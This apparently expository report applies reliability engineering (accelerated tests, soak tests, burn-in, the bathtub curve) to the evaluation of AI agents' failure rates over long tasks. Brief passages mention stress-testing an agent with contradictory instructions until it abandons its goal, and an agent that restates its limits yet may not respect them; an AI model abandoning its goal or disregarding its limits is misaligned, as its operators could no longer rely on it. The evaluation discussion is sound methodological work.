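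Leaving out data that don't fit is risky too. If analysts drop a group only because the line fits better without it, they assume the law they were supposed to test. Meeker advises understanding why observations are anomalous before acting on them, which again requires finding out how the units failed.

### How large an acceleration factor can be

Escobar and Meeker quote Evans, who in 1991 considered acceleration factors of 10 "not unreasonable" but said that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic".

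By that standard, much ordinary practice is doubtful. The Analog Devices factor is 77, and the estimate for generator insulation at its lowest test voltage is 23. Evans's figure is a rule of thumb, and the mathematics gives no reason to choose exactly 10, but some such limit makes sense because an error in the activation energy distorts larger factors more. In the Arrhenius law, the logarithm of the acceleration factor is proportional to that energy. If engineers overestimate it by 20%, a true factor of 10 becomes 16, a factor of 100 becomes about 250, and a factor of 1,000 becomes about 4,000. An error in the exponent of the inverse power law has the same effect. Larger factors also require higher stress, which makes a new failure mode more likely.

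The acceptable acceleration factor should therefore depend on how well engineers know the failure mechanism. They can justify a factor above 10 when the mechanism is a single reaction whose activation energy has been carefully measured, but they can't justify even a factor of 2 when the mechanism is unknown.

### Tests that only look for weaknesses

Quantitative accelerated tests are meant to estimate lifetime or failure rate in normal use, while qualitative ones raise the stress only to find weaknesses. The names are confusing because, as ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* explains, people have used "accelerated life testing" for every method of forcing products to fail sooner.

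The best-known qualitative method is highly accelerated life testing, or HALT. Engineers expose a prototype to rising temperature and vibration, separately and together, and to rapid temperature changes. They want to find the limits of the design while it is still cheap to change. Despite the name, the National Research Council does not count HALT as accelerated life testing, because the failures it produces are unlikely under normal conditions and the results are not intended for assessing reliability.

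Wayne Nelson, the statistician quoted earlier on motor insulation, calls qualitative tests "elephant tests". Escobar and Meeker say that when a product fails one, engineers must find the root cause and judge whether the same failure could happen in use. If it could, they change the design or the manufacturing process. Nelson describes a company that made a costly effort to remove a failure mode that high stress had caused and that would never have occurred in use.

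A qualitative test is attractive when nobody knows the law, because it does not need an acceleration factor. It still requires some understanding of the mechanism, since engineers cannot otherwise tell a real weakness from an artifact of the test. Nor can they use it to predict a lifetime, because they have no law to convert the results and because fixing the faults changes the product they tested. *More Pitfalls of Accelerated Tests* (2013), by Meeker and two colleagues, lists trying to predict life from a HALT as a pitfall.

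The distinction also applies to software. An evaluator who gives an AI agent many contradictory instructions until it abandons its goal may have found a weakness worth fixing, but does not know how often agents do so in ordinary runs.

### What licenses an extrapolation

Engineers have good grounds for extrapolating from high stress to normal use when they can meet five conditions:

1. The test produces the same failure mode as normal use, through the same mechanism. Engineers check this by examining failed units, ideally beside units that failed in service.

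2. A known law relates the stress to the speed of that mechanism, all the way down to normal use.

3. Units fail at several stress levels, the lowest of them as close to normal use as time allows. Meeker describes a test of 50 integrated circuits at each of five temperatures from 150 to 300 °C, meant to estimate life at 100 °C. Circuits failed only at 250 and 300 °C. A straight line can always pass through two points, so a good fit to those failures would have been no evidence for the law.

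4. The decision survives a sensitivity analysis, in which engineers repeat the forecast under every law and parameter value that they consider plausible. For the springs, Escobar and Meeker suggest that a cautious designer could simply assume the exponential law, which gives the shorter life.

5. Data from service agree with the forecast. The National Research Council warns that the first model linking extreme stress to normal use may often turn out to be invalid. It recommends a database that combines test results with records from the field, so that engineers can check such models.

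For long-lived products, service data often arrive too late. In 1972 AT&T introduced a new lead-acid battery with a predicted life of 70 years, based on an accelerated test. According to Meeker, the company installed hundreds of thousands during the 1970s. Problems began in 1978, and a large proportion of the batteries had to be replaced. General Electric stopped accelerated testing of a new refrigerator compressor after a year without failures, and had more than a million in service by 1987. The first one failed after a year and a half. Nearly all of them would have failed early, and replacing them cost the company more than $450 million.

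## Soak testing and ageing in ordinary software

Software can fail after running for a long time even though its instructions don't change, because a running program accumulates state, such as reserved memory, open files and elapsed time on its clock. This makes software the closest engineering precedent for an AI agent, whose weights also stay fixed while its context and notes grow.

### How engineers run a soak test

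Grafana, which makes monitoring and load-testing software, describes a soak test in its guide *The value of soak testing* as a variation on an average-load test. Engineers raise traffic to the average level, hold it there for hours instead of minutes, and then lower it. While traffic is steady, they record quantities such as memory in use, open connections and response time, and look for trends.

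The classic target of a soak test is a memory leak, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. A leak of 50 MB per hour adds only about 4 MB in a five-minute stress test, which is easy to miss, but a server with 8 GB to spare would run out after almost a week. Other faults also build up over time. A program may fail to return a database connection after certain errors, so that new requests eventually have to wait, or it may write log files until the disk is full. Response times can also rise so slowly that an alarm set at a fixed level never goes off.

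Testing under a heavier load is a poor substitute for testing for longer. Ten times the traffic speeds up a leak that occurs on every request, but it doesn't speed up the growth of a log file that grows at a fixed hourly rate. Memory faults therefore often escape testing, and Langner and Andrzejak (2013) say in *Detection and Root Cause Analysis of Memory-Related Software Aging Defects* that people usually discover them only in production.

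Short tests can also raise false alarms. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2014), in *Software Rejuvenation Scheduling Using Accelerated Life Testing*, ran an online bookstore with 100 simulated customers. Temporary data filled its memory at about 2,460 bytes per second until the system cleared it, roughly once an hour. The lasting leak was only about 12 bytes per second, so an engineer who watched for half an hour would have overestimated it by a factor of about 200. Grottke, Li and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Software Aging in a Web Server*, found that accounting for regular cycles in a server's resource use helped to predict it. A soak test therefore has to cover several cycles before the trend in resource use is a reliable sign of ageing.

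### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for over 100 hours. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the system stayed on.

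The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1, a number that has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. According to Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the value that the computer stored was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. An hour contains 3,600 seconds, so after n hours the error is

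3,600 × n × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.00343 × n seconds

This comes to 0.0275 seconds after 8 hours and 0.343 seconds after 100 hours. The error displaced the "range gate", the region of sky in which the radar next looked for the missile. GAO lists the displacement:

| Hours of operation | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
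| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Two weeks before the attack, the US Army received Israeli recordings in which the gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. The system loses its target at a shift of 50%. Because the shift is proportional to time, it grows by 2.5% per hour and reaches 50% after 20 hours. This is a degradation test as described earlier, with a measured decline, a law for how it progresses and a failure threshold. The battery would have passed a test that checked only whether it could still track a missile after 8 hours.

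Army officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and corrected the software, but they did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. They assumed nobody would leave one on that long, since its designers had meant it to operate for only a few hours in one place. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a length. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

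Anyone who knew the stored value of 0.1 could have calculated the 100-hour error without running the system, or checked it in a few minutes by starting the clock at 100 hours. Without that knowledge, it would have been much harder to predict the error from the 8-hour recording, because the shift might have levelled off or jumped later.

Skeel adds a detail that GAO leaves out. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times carry the same error, it almost disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. Programmers adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate conversion routine, but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the whole accumulated error remained. A long soak test of the older software could have gone well and given no warning about the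 modified version. (Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might not have saved the barracks.)

After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long runs did not cause other problems. The clock calculation could not show this because it covers only one failure mechanism.

### A counter that overflowed after 248 days

The Patriot's error grew steadily, so engineers could have measured it early. A fault in the Boeing 787 produced no gradual error before the failure. A directive from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published in the Federal Register (2015), concerned the units that control the aircraft's generators. Each contained a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power and sent the unit into a failsafe mode. The four main units ran the same software, so having four gave no protection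 if they had been switched on together. All four would enter failsafe mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight.

The directive does not describe the counter, but it was probably a signed 32-bit integer counting hundredths of a second, which would overflow after 2³¹ counts, or 248.6 days.

If a unit has only this fault, its survival function is 1 until day 248 and 0 afterwards. A 247-day soak test would have missed the fault, even with a thousand units. Trends in memory or response time would not have revealed it either, because the growing counter did no harm until it reached its limit.

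A test engineer can expose such a fault within minutes by starting the counter just short of its limit. Linux developers did this with the operating system's own clock counter. Schmielau (2001), in *config option to debug jiffies wraps*, offered an optional change that moved the overflow on 32-bit machines from 497 days after start-up to five minutes. Schmielau's *make jiffies wrap 5 min after boot* (2003) made the early overflow unconditional in the development version, so that programmers would run into their own mistakes. Morton (2003), in *Re: 2.5.64 and jiffies wrap*, reported that the early overflow had led a colleague to a fault in a disk-controller driver that would have made 64-bit machines fail after 49 days.

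The method cuts the wait from 49 days to five minutes, a factor of about 14,000, without running anything in the machine faster or under greater stress. It ages only the count and leaves the rest of the machine new, so it would not reveal a memory leak. The programmers also had to choose the right starting value. Morton explained that on 64-bit machines the chosen value exposed code that kept only 32 bits of the count, which proved more useful than testing for an overflow of all 64.

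The counterpart for an agent is to start a fresh copy with a long history already in its context. But a history is more complex than a single number, and if the evaluator writes it instead of saving it from a real long run, it may leave out what causes drift.

As an immediate remedy, the FAA required operators to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days. The job took about an hour and cost $85. In 2018, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* required operators to install new software instead.

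### Software ageing and rejuvenation

Engineers call the build-up of such problems in a running program software ageing. Leaked memory is a common cause, and Zhao and colleagues also list unreleased locks, threads that never end, and fragmented storage. The usual treatment is a restart, such as the 787's 120-day power-down. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995), a paper from AT&T Bell Laboratories, defines rejuvenation as stopping a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. For a server meant to run for ever, the paper recommends doing this regularly, when the server is least busy.

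Planned restarts, known as rejuvenation, make sense only if the hazard rate rises with running time. If the rate is constant, they only add interruptions. In *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation*, Bao, Sun and Trivedi (2005) proved that the failure rate in a mathematical model of a server settles to a constant when there are no leaks and rises as leaks accumulate. A soak test can therefore help engineers decide whether restarts are worthwhile, because a steady climb in memory use is a reason to expect a rising hazard rate.

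Zhao and colleagues estimated that their bookstore server would run for 88 days on average before failing. Assuming that a planned restart takes one minute and recovery from a crash takes five, they calculated that restarting the server about every 69 days would keep it available for the largest share of the time. Their fitted Weibull curve implies that about 0.9% of servers would already have failed by then. The curve's shape parameter was about 17, which means that failures cluster tightly around the average, so a restart shortly before the average prevents nearly all of them.

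Restarting an agent can lose more information than restarting a web server. The server's customer and order records are in a database and survive the restart, but an agent's context may hold the only record of what it has tried and why. Clearing the context removes accumulated mistakes and also removes that record, unless the agent has saved the useful part elsewhere.

### Speeding up a memory leak

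Engineers need to know how long a program lasts to schedule restarts, but measuring this at ordinary load can take months. Matias, Barbetta and colleagues (2010), in *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments*, used a method from hardware engineering, the accelerated degradation test, to cut the experimental time by a factor of about 685. They first ran designed experiments to identify "aging factors", features of the workload that made a web server deteriorate faster, and then used these factors as the stressors in the test. Software had no established law relating stress to lifetime, so they compared several candidates and, according to Zhao and colleagues, recommended the inverse power law that engineers use for voltage.

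A companion study, *Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure* (Matias, Trivedi and Maciel, 2010), compared a forecast with observed failures. The researchers ran a web server under raised stress until it failed, estimated its lifetime in normal use, and then collected failure times from the real server without acceleration. The observed mean time to failure was inside the 90% confidence interval of the estimate. This is encouraging, but the study tested one system, compared only the mean, and reduced test time only sevenfold, so it provides little evidence on whether a forecast with a 685-fold reduction would be equally good.

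Zhao and colleagues extrapolated much further beyond their data, and published enough detail to show why the method works. They added code to the bookstore's search page that leaked about 1 MB of memory after a random number of visits. They set four leak rates by changing how often this happened, and ran the server to failure seven times at each rate. The last column below is the leak rate multiplied by the lifetime.

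| Leak rate (kB per second) | Mean time to failure (seconds) | Memory lost by then (kB) |
|---|---|---|
| 149.6 | 765 | 114,475 |
| 82.5 | 1,386 | 114,331 |
| 58.1 | 1,938 | 112,654 |
| 47.3 | 2,334 | 110,458 |

The server failed each time after losing about the same amount of memory, so its lifetime should equal the free memory divided by the leak rate. This is an inverse power law with an exponent of 1. The fitted exponent was 0.98, with a 90% interval from 0.94 to 1.02.

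Without the added code, the bookstore leaked an average of 0.0124 kB per second over 4.6 days. Extrapolating to that rate gave the mean lifetime of 88 days, with an interval from 62 to 125 days. The slowest accelerated tests had taken about 39 minutes, so the acceleration factor was at least 3,000, far above the 10 that Evans considered reasonable. Such a factor is defensible if the server fails only by running out of memory, because simple arithmetic then gives the same relation between leak rate and lifetime at every rate.

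The forecast is still sensitive to small errors in the exponent. An exponent of exactly 1 would give about 105 days instead of 88. The problem is more worrying in an earlier version of the experiment, *Injecting Memory Leaks to Accelerate Software Failures* (2011), in which Zhao, Jin and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.90 to lognormal lifetimes and forecast 24 days. The same data with an exponent of 1 give roughly 64 days. A Weibull model that fitted nearly as well gave 10 days, although its published parameters imply about 17. The test covered only a threefold range of leak rates, and the forecast was for a rate about 4,500 times lower than the slowest rate tested. When extrapolating that far, the choice of exponent affects the forecast more than anything in the data, and the best reason for choosing 1 is the tank analogy, in which lifetime is inversely proportional to leak rate.

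Zhao and colleagues checked the 88-day estimate with a computer simulation, which gave an average of 87 days, rather than by running the bookstore for that long. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated servers leaked about 9% faster than the real one. The simulation was also built around the same leak, so it could not reveal a different cause of failure, such as fragmented memory, that might stop the real server first.

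An acceleration factor has to come from a mechanism, but the mechanism need not be physical or chemical. In the bookstore, a known quantity accumulates until it reaches a known limit, and raising the leak rate brings the same failure sooner. An evaluator can use this reasoning to predict when an agent's context will fill up, because the rate at which tokens accumulate is easy to measure. The reasoning does not apply to predicting when the agent will abandon its goal, because nobody has identified a quantity whose build-up causes that failure at a known level.

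### What a soak test without failures supports

Suppose that a system runs for a time T without failing. If its hazard rate is a constant λ, the probability of this result is exp(−λT). Setting the probability to 5% gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T

A system with a hazard rate above 3/T would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, so engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T.

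After 1,000 hours without a failure, the bound is 0.003 failures per hour, which corresponds to a mean lifetime of 334 hours, a third of the length of the test. A system with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. One clean soak test therefore doesn't rule out a failure rate so high that the next run of the same length would probably fail.

The bound also assumes a constant hazard. If Boeing had tested 1,000 of the faulty generator-control units for 100 days each and seen no failures in those 100,000 unit-days, the formula would have put the mean lifetime above 33,000 days, or about 91 years. But every unit would have failed on day 248, because the hazard was not constant.

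Counting whole runs avoids this assumption. If 1% of full-length runs fail, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. An evaluator who completes 299 runs without a failure can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such runs fail, even if the hazard changes during a run. For an agent that works for 11 days, as in the Fermat project, 299 runs add up to nine years of operation, though they can be done in parallel. The runs must resemble real use, and the result applies only to runs of that length or shorter.

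### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Some systems need failure rates so low that no practical amount of testing can confirm them. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. That rate still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the 3/T rule, supporting it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

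Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini analyse test data from a command and control system whose programmers repaired each fault after it caused a failure. The total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Between those failures, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. This is because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later repairs remove faults that rarely caused failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

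Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to doubt that accelerated testing can solve this problem. They argue that software failures come from particular and unobvious combinations of events, not from too much of some identifiable stress. They add that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of a program's environment well enough to predict its reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. Later work on memory leaks shows that their first point has exceptions, because a leaking server does fail from too much of an identifiable stress. Their argument still holds for a fault triggered by one rare combination of inputs, since running out of memory sooner does not make that combination more likely.

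A repair can introduce a new fault, as the partial correction to the Patriot's clock did. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the only way to gain high confidence in a repair seems to be running the repaired program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Replacing the model inside an agent changes far more than a typical repair does, so failure-free hours with the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

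## Burn-in, the bathtub curve and whether AI agents have early failures to screen out

Soak tests are meant to expose failures that come late in a long run. Many products also fail unusually often when new, and makers use burn-in to trigger those early failures before delivery.

Engineers describe this pattern with the bathtub curve, a graph of hazard rate against age. According to NIST, this curve has appeared repeatedly in failure rates calculated for many kinds of mechanical and electronic equipment. The hazard starts high and falls rapidly, typically for several weeks to a few months. It then stays roughly level for most of the product's useful life and rises again as materials wear out. Engineers call the early period "infant mortality", a term they took from actuaries.

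Burn-in uses only the first part of the curve. The maker tries to get every unit through the period of high hazard before delivery.

### A standard procedure for microchips

*MIL-STD-883E*, an older revision of the US military's test standard for microcircuits, includes a burn-in meant to remove devices whose manufacturing defects would make them fail early. The maker keeps the chips powered at 125 °C or hotter for at least 160 hours, or 240 hours for the stricter class S. The maker then measures them at 25 °C within 96 hours of the end of burn-in to find the failures. A batch that misses this deadline must go through at least another 24 hours of burn-in.

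The minimum burn-in time drops from 160 hours at 125 °C to 80 hours at 150 °C. Under the Arrhenius law, this halving corresponds to an activation energy of about 0.4 eV. At that energy, 160 hours at 125 °C age a chip as much as about 1,900 hours (11 weeks) at 55 °C, which is within NIST's range for early failures. For a failure mechanism with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the same burn-in would age the chip as much as about 17 months at 55 °C.

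Burn-in depends less on the accuracy of the law than an accelerated life test does, because nobody uses burn-in to forecast a lifetime. The maker only needs conditions that make defective chips fail within days without shortening the life of good ones much.

### Why the hazard falls

Baker (2019), in *New survival distributions that quantify the gain from eliminating flawed components*, says that a falling hazard must nearly always come from a mixture of weaker and stronger units. It rarely comes from units becoming more reliable with age, and the literature contains only two exceptions: metal that hardens as it is worked and concrete that strengthens as it dries.

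Suppose that 10% of a batch are weak units with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and the other 90% are strong units with a constant hazard of 0.0001 per hour. The hazard of the whole batch is the average over the units still working:

h(t) = [0.1 × 0.1 × exp(−0.1t) + 0.9 × 0.0001 × exp(−0.0001t)] / [0.1 × exp(−0.1t) + 0.9 × exp(−0.0001t)]

For a batch of 1,000 units, this gives:

| Hours of running | Weak units left | Strong units left | Hazard of the batch (per hour) |
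|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 37 | 899 | 0.0040 |
| 24 | 9 | 898 | 0.0011 |
| 48 | 0.8 | 896 | 0.0002 |
| 96 | less than 0.01 | 891 | 0.0001 |

The hazard falls about fiftyfold in 48 hours although no unit has improved. The weak ones have simply failed and left the batch.

Without burn-in, about 10.9% of these units would fail in a customer's first 100 hours, compared with about 1.1% after a 48-hour burn-in. The maker loses roughly a tenth of the batch, including about four strong units. Another 48 hours would remove the last weak unit, if there is one, and destroy about four more strong units. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a failure in service costs. Block and Savits (1997), in *Burn-In*, treat the choice of the best duration as one of the main themes of burn-in research.

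If the strong units eventually wear out, the hazard rises again and the curve looks like a bathtub. But a batch can contain weak units without any early fall in the hazard. In one of Baker's models, where the best units wear out, the bathtub shape appears only if removing the inferior units would more than double the average lifetime. If there are fewer inferior units, or they are closer in quality to the rest, the hazard rises from the start. Such a batch would benefit from better manufacturing but not from burn-in.

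### When burn-in does harm

A unit that has survived a burn-in of b hours has this chance of lasting another t hours:

S(b + t) / S(b) = exp(−[H(b + t) − H(b)])

The chance that a new unit lasts t hours is exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the total hazard over those hours. Burn-in for b hours therefore improves a unit's chance of lasting another t hours only if the hazard adds up to less between b and b + t than over a new unit's first t hours. This is true whenever the hazard falls with age. If the hazard is constant, a burned-in unit has the same chance as a new one, and the maker has wasted time and units.

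If the hazard rises with use, burn-in makes the delivered product worse. The fuel pumps from earlier have a rising hazard, with a Weibull shape of 1.5. Running each pump for 160 hours before sale would remove only about 0.3% of them. The proportion of delivered pumps that fail in their first 800 hours of use would rise from 3.1% to 3.8%, because every customer would receive a slightly worn pump.

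Burn-in can also damage units. Pecht reports that handling can bend a chip's leads or expose it to static electricity. In tests that Swanson and Licari published in 1986, many sealed packages leaked over ten times faster after burn-in than before because their seals had opened. Moisture in the packages also rose from under 1,000 parts per million to between 3,000 and 5,000 as their epoxy adhesives gave off gas.

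Pecht's broader complaint is that makers burned in chips out of habit, without knowing which defects they were looking for. Few failure mechanisms in chips depend strongly on steady heat, so holding every chip at 125 °C exposed few defects. Durations also varied widely. Integrated Device Technology, for example, ran its military chips for 160 hours and its commercial ones for 16 at the same minimum temperature. Motorola's findings gave some support for a limit of about 160 hours, since most of the failures came within that time and few or none in the next 1,000.

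### Doubts about the bathtub curve

Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, conclude that a practical hazard function is unlikely to be falling at the very start of life, and they urge great care in using the curve to justify burn-in. Even a weak unit may take some time to fail. Suppose the weak 10% in the example have Weibull lifetimes with shape 2 and scale 10 hours, so their hazard starts at zero. The hazard of the whole batch then climbs from about 0.0001 per hour to about 0.009 after seven hours before falling. A seven-hour burn-in would remove 39% of the weak units but deliver the batch when its hazard was close to its peak. The objection is strongest against short burn-ins, since the hazard in this example is back near 0.0001 by 30 hours.

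Airline data also cast doubt on how widely the bathtub curve applies. In 1978 Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, United Airlines engineers according to *Failure probability curves* (Zabawski, 2018), published six patterns of how the likelihood of failure changes with age. Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns* reports that only 4% of the airline's items followed the bathtub curve and that 89% had no wear-out period.

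These figures are only weak evidence against burn-in, which needs just the early part of the bathtub curve. An item that fails often when new has that part even if it never wears out. Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* compares the airline data with two other studies, including one by the Navy. The full curve fitted only 3% to 4% of items, but most items had early failures. The exception was the Navy study, where most items had none. Reliabilityweb repeats the explanation that crews and yards test and run in naval equipment thoroughly before it enters service. If that is right, burn-in reduced early failures in service, but nobody compared these items with similar ones that had not been run in.

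More recent evidence from hard disks is mixed. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* covers 504,624 drives and 31,881 failures. The hazard of the whole fleet falls in early life and rises at older ages. The paper also cites an earlier study of about 100,000 drives, in which Schroeder and Gibson found that replacement rates rose steadily with age and that early wear-out mattered more than infant mortality. The Backblaze fleet also combines 99 drive models. If some models have higher failure rates than others, pooling them can produce an early fall in the hazard, just as pooling weak and strong units can.

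A generic bathtub curve can give bad forecasts even when its shape is right. Researchers who simulate data storage have often used a fixed curve made from three Weibull hazards with shape parameters of 0.5, 1 and 3. It predicted 2.4 times as many failures as Backblaze recorded. A manufacturer who used such a curve to set the length of a burn-in, without data on the product itself, could make an equally large error.

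### Reliability growth

Burn-in does not remove the cause of weak units, so the next batch will contain just as many. Engineers can instead find and remove the cause. The National Research Council uses the term "reliability growth" for improvement that comes from discovering how a system fails, analysing the failure and correcting it effectively. The usual programme is to test, analyse, fix and then test again to check whether the fix worked.

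In the example of weak and strong units, suppose the maker traces the weak 10% to a faulty machine and repairs it. About 1.0% of new units would then fail in a customer's first 100 hours, compared with 1.1% after burn-in. The maker would no longer throw away a tenth of each batch or burn in every unit for 48 hours.

The two methods can work together, since burn-in gives engineers the failed units they need to find the cause. Pecht recommends burn-in for products still in development, partly for this reason. For a standard design from a mature factory, Pecht recommends it only if products returned by customers show early failures.

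### Copies of a model share the same weights

Burn-in works on chips because each chip has its own defects and keeps them. Copies of a language model have the same weights, so they are all equally likely to make a given mistake in the same situation, and there are no weak copies to remove. If an evaluator ran 1,000 copies for 48 hours, kept only those that had not failed and restarted them with an empty context, the survivors would be no more reliable than the discarded copies restarted the same way.

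Individual installations can still be defective. One server may lack a password the agent needs or have an outdated version of a tool, and the agent on it will fail early. A short trial of each installation would find such faults. This is burn-in in the ordinary sense, but it screens the software around the model rather than the model itself.

The other differences between runs come from tasks, contexts and accumulated memory. The closest engineering parallel is a product that different customers use under different conditions. *How do heterogeneities in operating environments affect field failure predictions* (2014) shows mathematically that a product whose hazard rises steadily in the laboratory can have a very high hazard early in its service life, simply because operating conditions vary. A maker who sees those early failures may wrongly blame defective units. Factory burn-in would not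 prevent these failures, because the harsh conditions are at the customers' sites.

The numbers from the batch of weak and strong units can also describe an agent's tasks. Suppose the agent fails at a rate of 0.1 per step on 10% of its tasks and 0.0001 per step on the rest. The hazard across all its runs again falls from about 0.010 to 0.0002 by step 48. An agent that reaches step 48 without failing is almost certainly working on an easy task, so the rest of that run should go well. But its next task is a new draw from the same mixture, and the hazard returns to 0.010. Burn-in works for chips because a chip strong enough to pass stays strong in service, but the agent's survival to step 48 is evidence only about its current task.

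A falling hazard in records of agent runs is therefore not enough reason to trust an agent that has been working for a long time. An evaluator can investigate why the hazard falls by running the agent many times on the same task. If the hazard still falls, differences between tasks cannot be the explanation.

### Discarding runs that go wrong early

Stopping bad runs early is the practice that most closely resembles burn-in. The unit being screened is a single run, including its context. Runs of the same task can differ because a model chooses its outputs partly at random. In one run the agent may misread an instruction at the second step and build on the mistake, while in another it reads the instruction correctly. Stopping the first run and continuing the second removes a weak unit without changing the agent's design.

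This method works only as well as the check that finds the bad runs. Electrical measurements usually reveal a failed chip, but an agent that has misread its instructions may keep working smoothly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain such a mistake and a check finds 80 of them. Of the 920 runs that continue, 20 (2.2%) are still bad. A check that looked only for error messages might find very few of the 100. Engineers face a milder version of this problem when units take too long to fail completely, and Baker notes that they often measure partial deterioration during burn-in instead. An evaluator could likewise ask the agent to restate its goal and limits after the first few steps, although an agent that answers correctly may still not respect them.

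Restarting also fails when the task itself causes the trouble. Every new run meets the same difficulty, so an operator who keeps discarding runs will never finish the job. If the operator gives up on such tasks, the failure rate among the remaining runs will fall because the hard tasks have been removed. An honest report would give the proportion of runs discarded alongside the failure rate of the rest.

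Checking an agent for early failures adds little time because its first steps are already part of its job, whereas the hours a chip spends in burn-in produce nothing for the customer. But discarding a run at step 48 does not undo an email the agent sent or a file it deleted at step 10.

### Trying a new version on limited traffic

A developer may give a new version of an agent a small share of users' requests before releasing it to everyone. This trial resembles burn-in in that it comes before full service and is meant to catch early failures, but it tests a sample of runs to judge the whole design. The developer does not sort good copies from bad, because every copy has the same weights.

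The trial is an acceptance test if the developer uses the result only to decide whether to release or withdraw the version. The National Research Council describes similar tests for deciding whether to accept a batch of equipment. If the developer instead finds a fault, corrects it and tries the corrected version, the process is reliability growth.

A small trial can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 runs a day and the new version receives 1% of them. A fault that affects one run in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing on the first day and about a 50% chance within a week. After full release it would appear about ten times a day. The trial must also last at least as long as the runs it is meant to test, whatever share of the traffic the new version receives.

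In the months after an agent's release, the overall failure rate may fall as developers correct faults and users learn which requests to avoid. Plotted against the date, this decline can look like the first part of a bathtub curve. But it comes from changes in the agent's design and use, and the hazard within each run may still be flat or rising. The Backblaze analysis has a similar difficulty, because drives age while newer models join the fleet. The effects of age and date are easier to separate for agents, because new runs start every day and an evaluator can compare runs that have reached the same step on different dates.

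### Letting an agent's memory fill

Some agents keep notes between sessions. A new one has no notes on its user's files or preferences, so it may make mistakes. Its owner might supervise it closely for a month while it builds up those notes, and then trust it with more.

If the agent does make fewer mistakes after a month, it is one of the rare cases where the unit itself improves, much as concrete gets stronger as it hardens. This differs from burn-in because the owner removes no defective units. It counts as reliability growth only if somebody finds a fault and corrects the design, for example by changing the rules for what the agent writes down.

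The improvement is far from certain, because memory can also collect errors, and recall tended to get worse in the tests by Zhu, Ro and colleagues. An agent whose memory deteriorates in this way is like the fuel pump, and running it for a month before giving it serious work would make it less reliable.

An evaluator can tell which of these is happening by giving the same tasks to two groups of fresh copies of the agent, one with its starting memory and one with its memory after a month. Selection cannot explain a difference between the groups, because nobody has discarded any runs.

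Memories also differ from one agent to another, so some agents can be weak units even though they all have the same weights. An operator could let 20 agents build up memories on similar work, test each memory on a fixed set of tasks and delete the bad ones. This would be true burn-in, applied to the memory. Unlike a chip maker, the operator could also copy the best memory into all 20 agents. The copies would share any error the tests missed, so all 20 agents could fail in the same way.

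## How an AI agent's failure rate changes over the length of a task

Burn-in helps only when the failure rate falls with age, and planned restarts help only when it rises, so adapting either method to AI agents requires knowing how an agent's failure rate changes as it works. Most published estimates come from the runs METR uses to measure time horizons, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from those runs.

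### How METR measures time horizons

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in its suite. It then tests the agent on the tasks, with about eight runs per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that predicts the success rate from the human time t:

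S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls around it. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. METR also reports the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. On this curve, that length is h × 4^(−1/β), or a quarter of the time horizon when β is 1.

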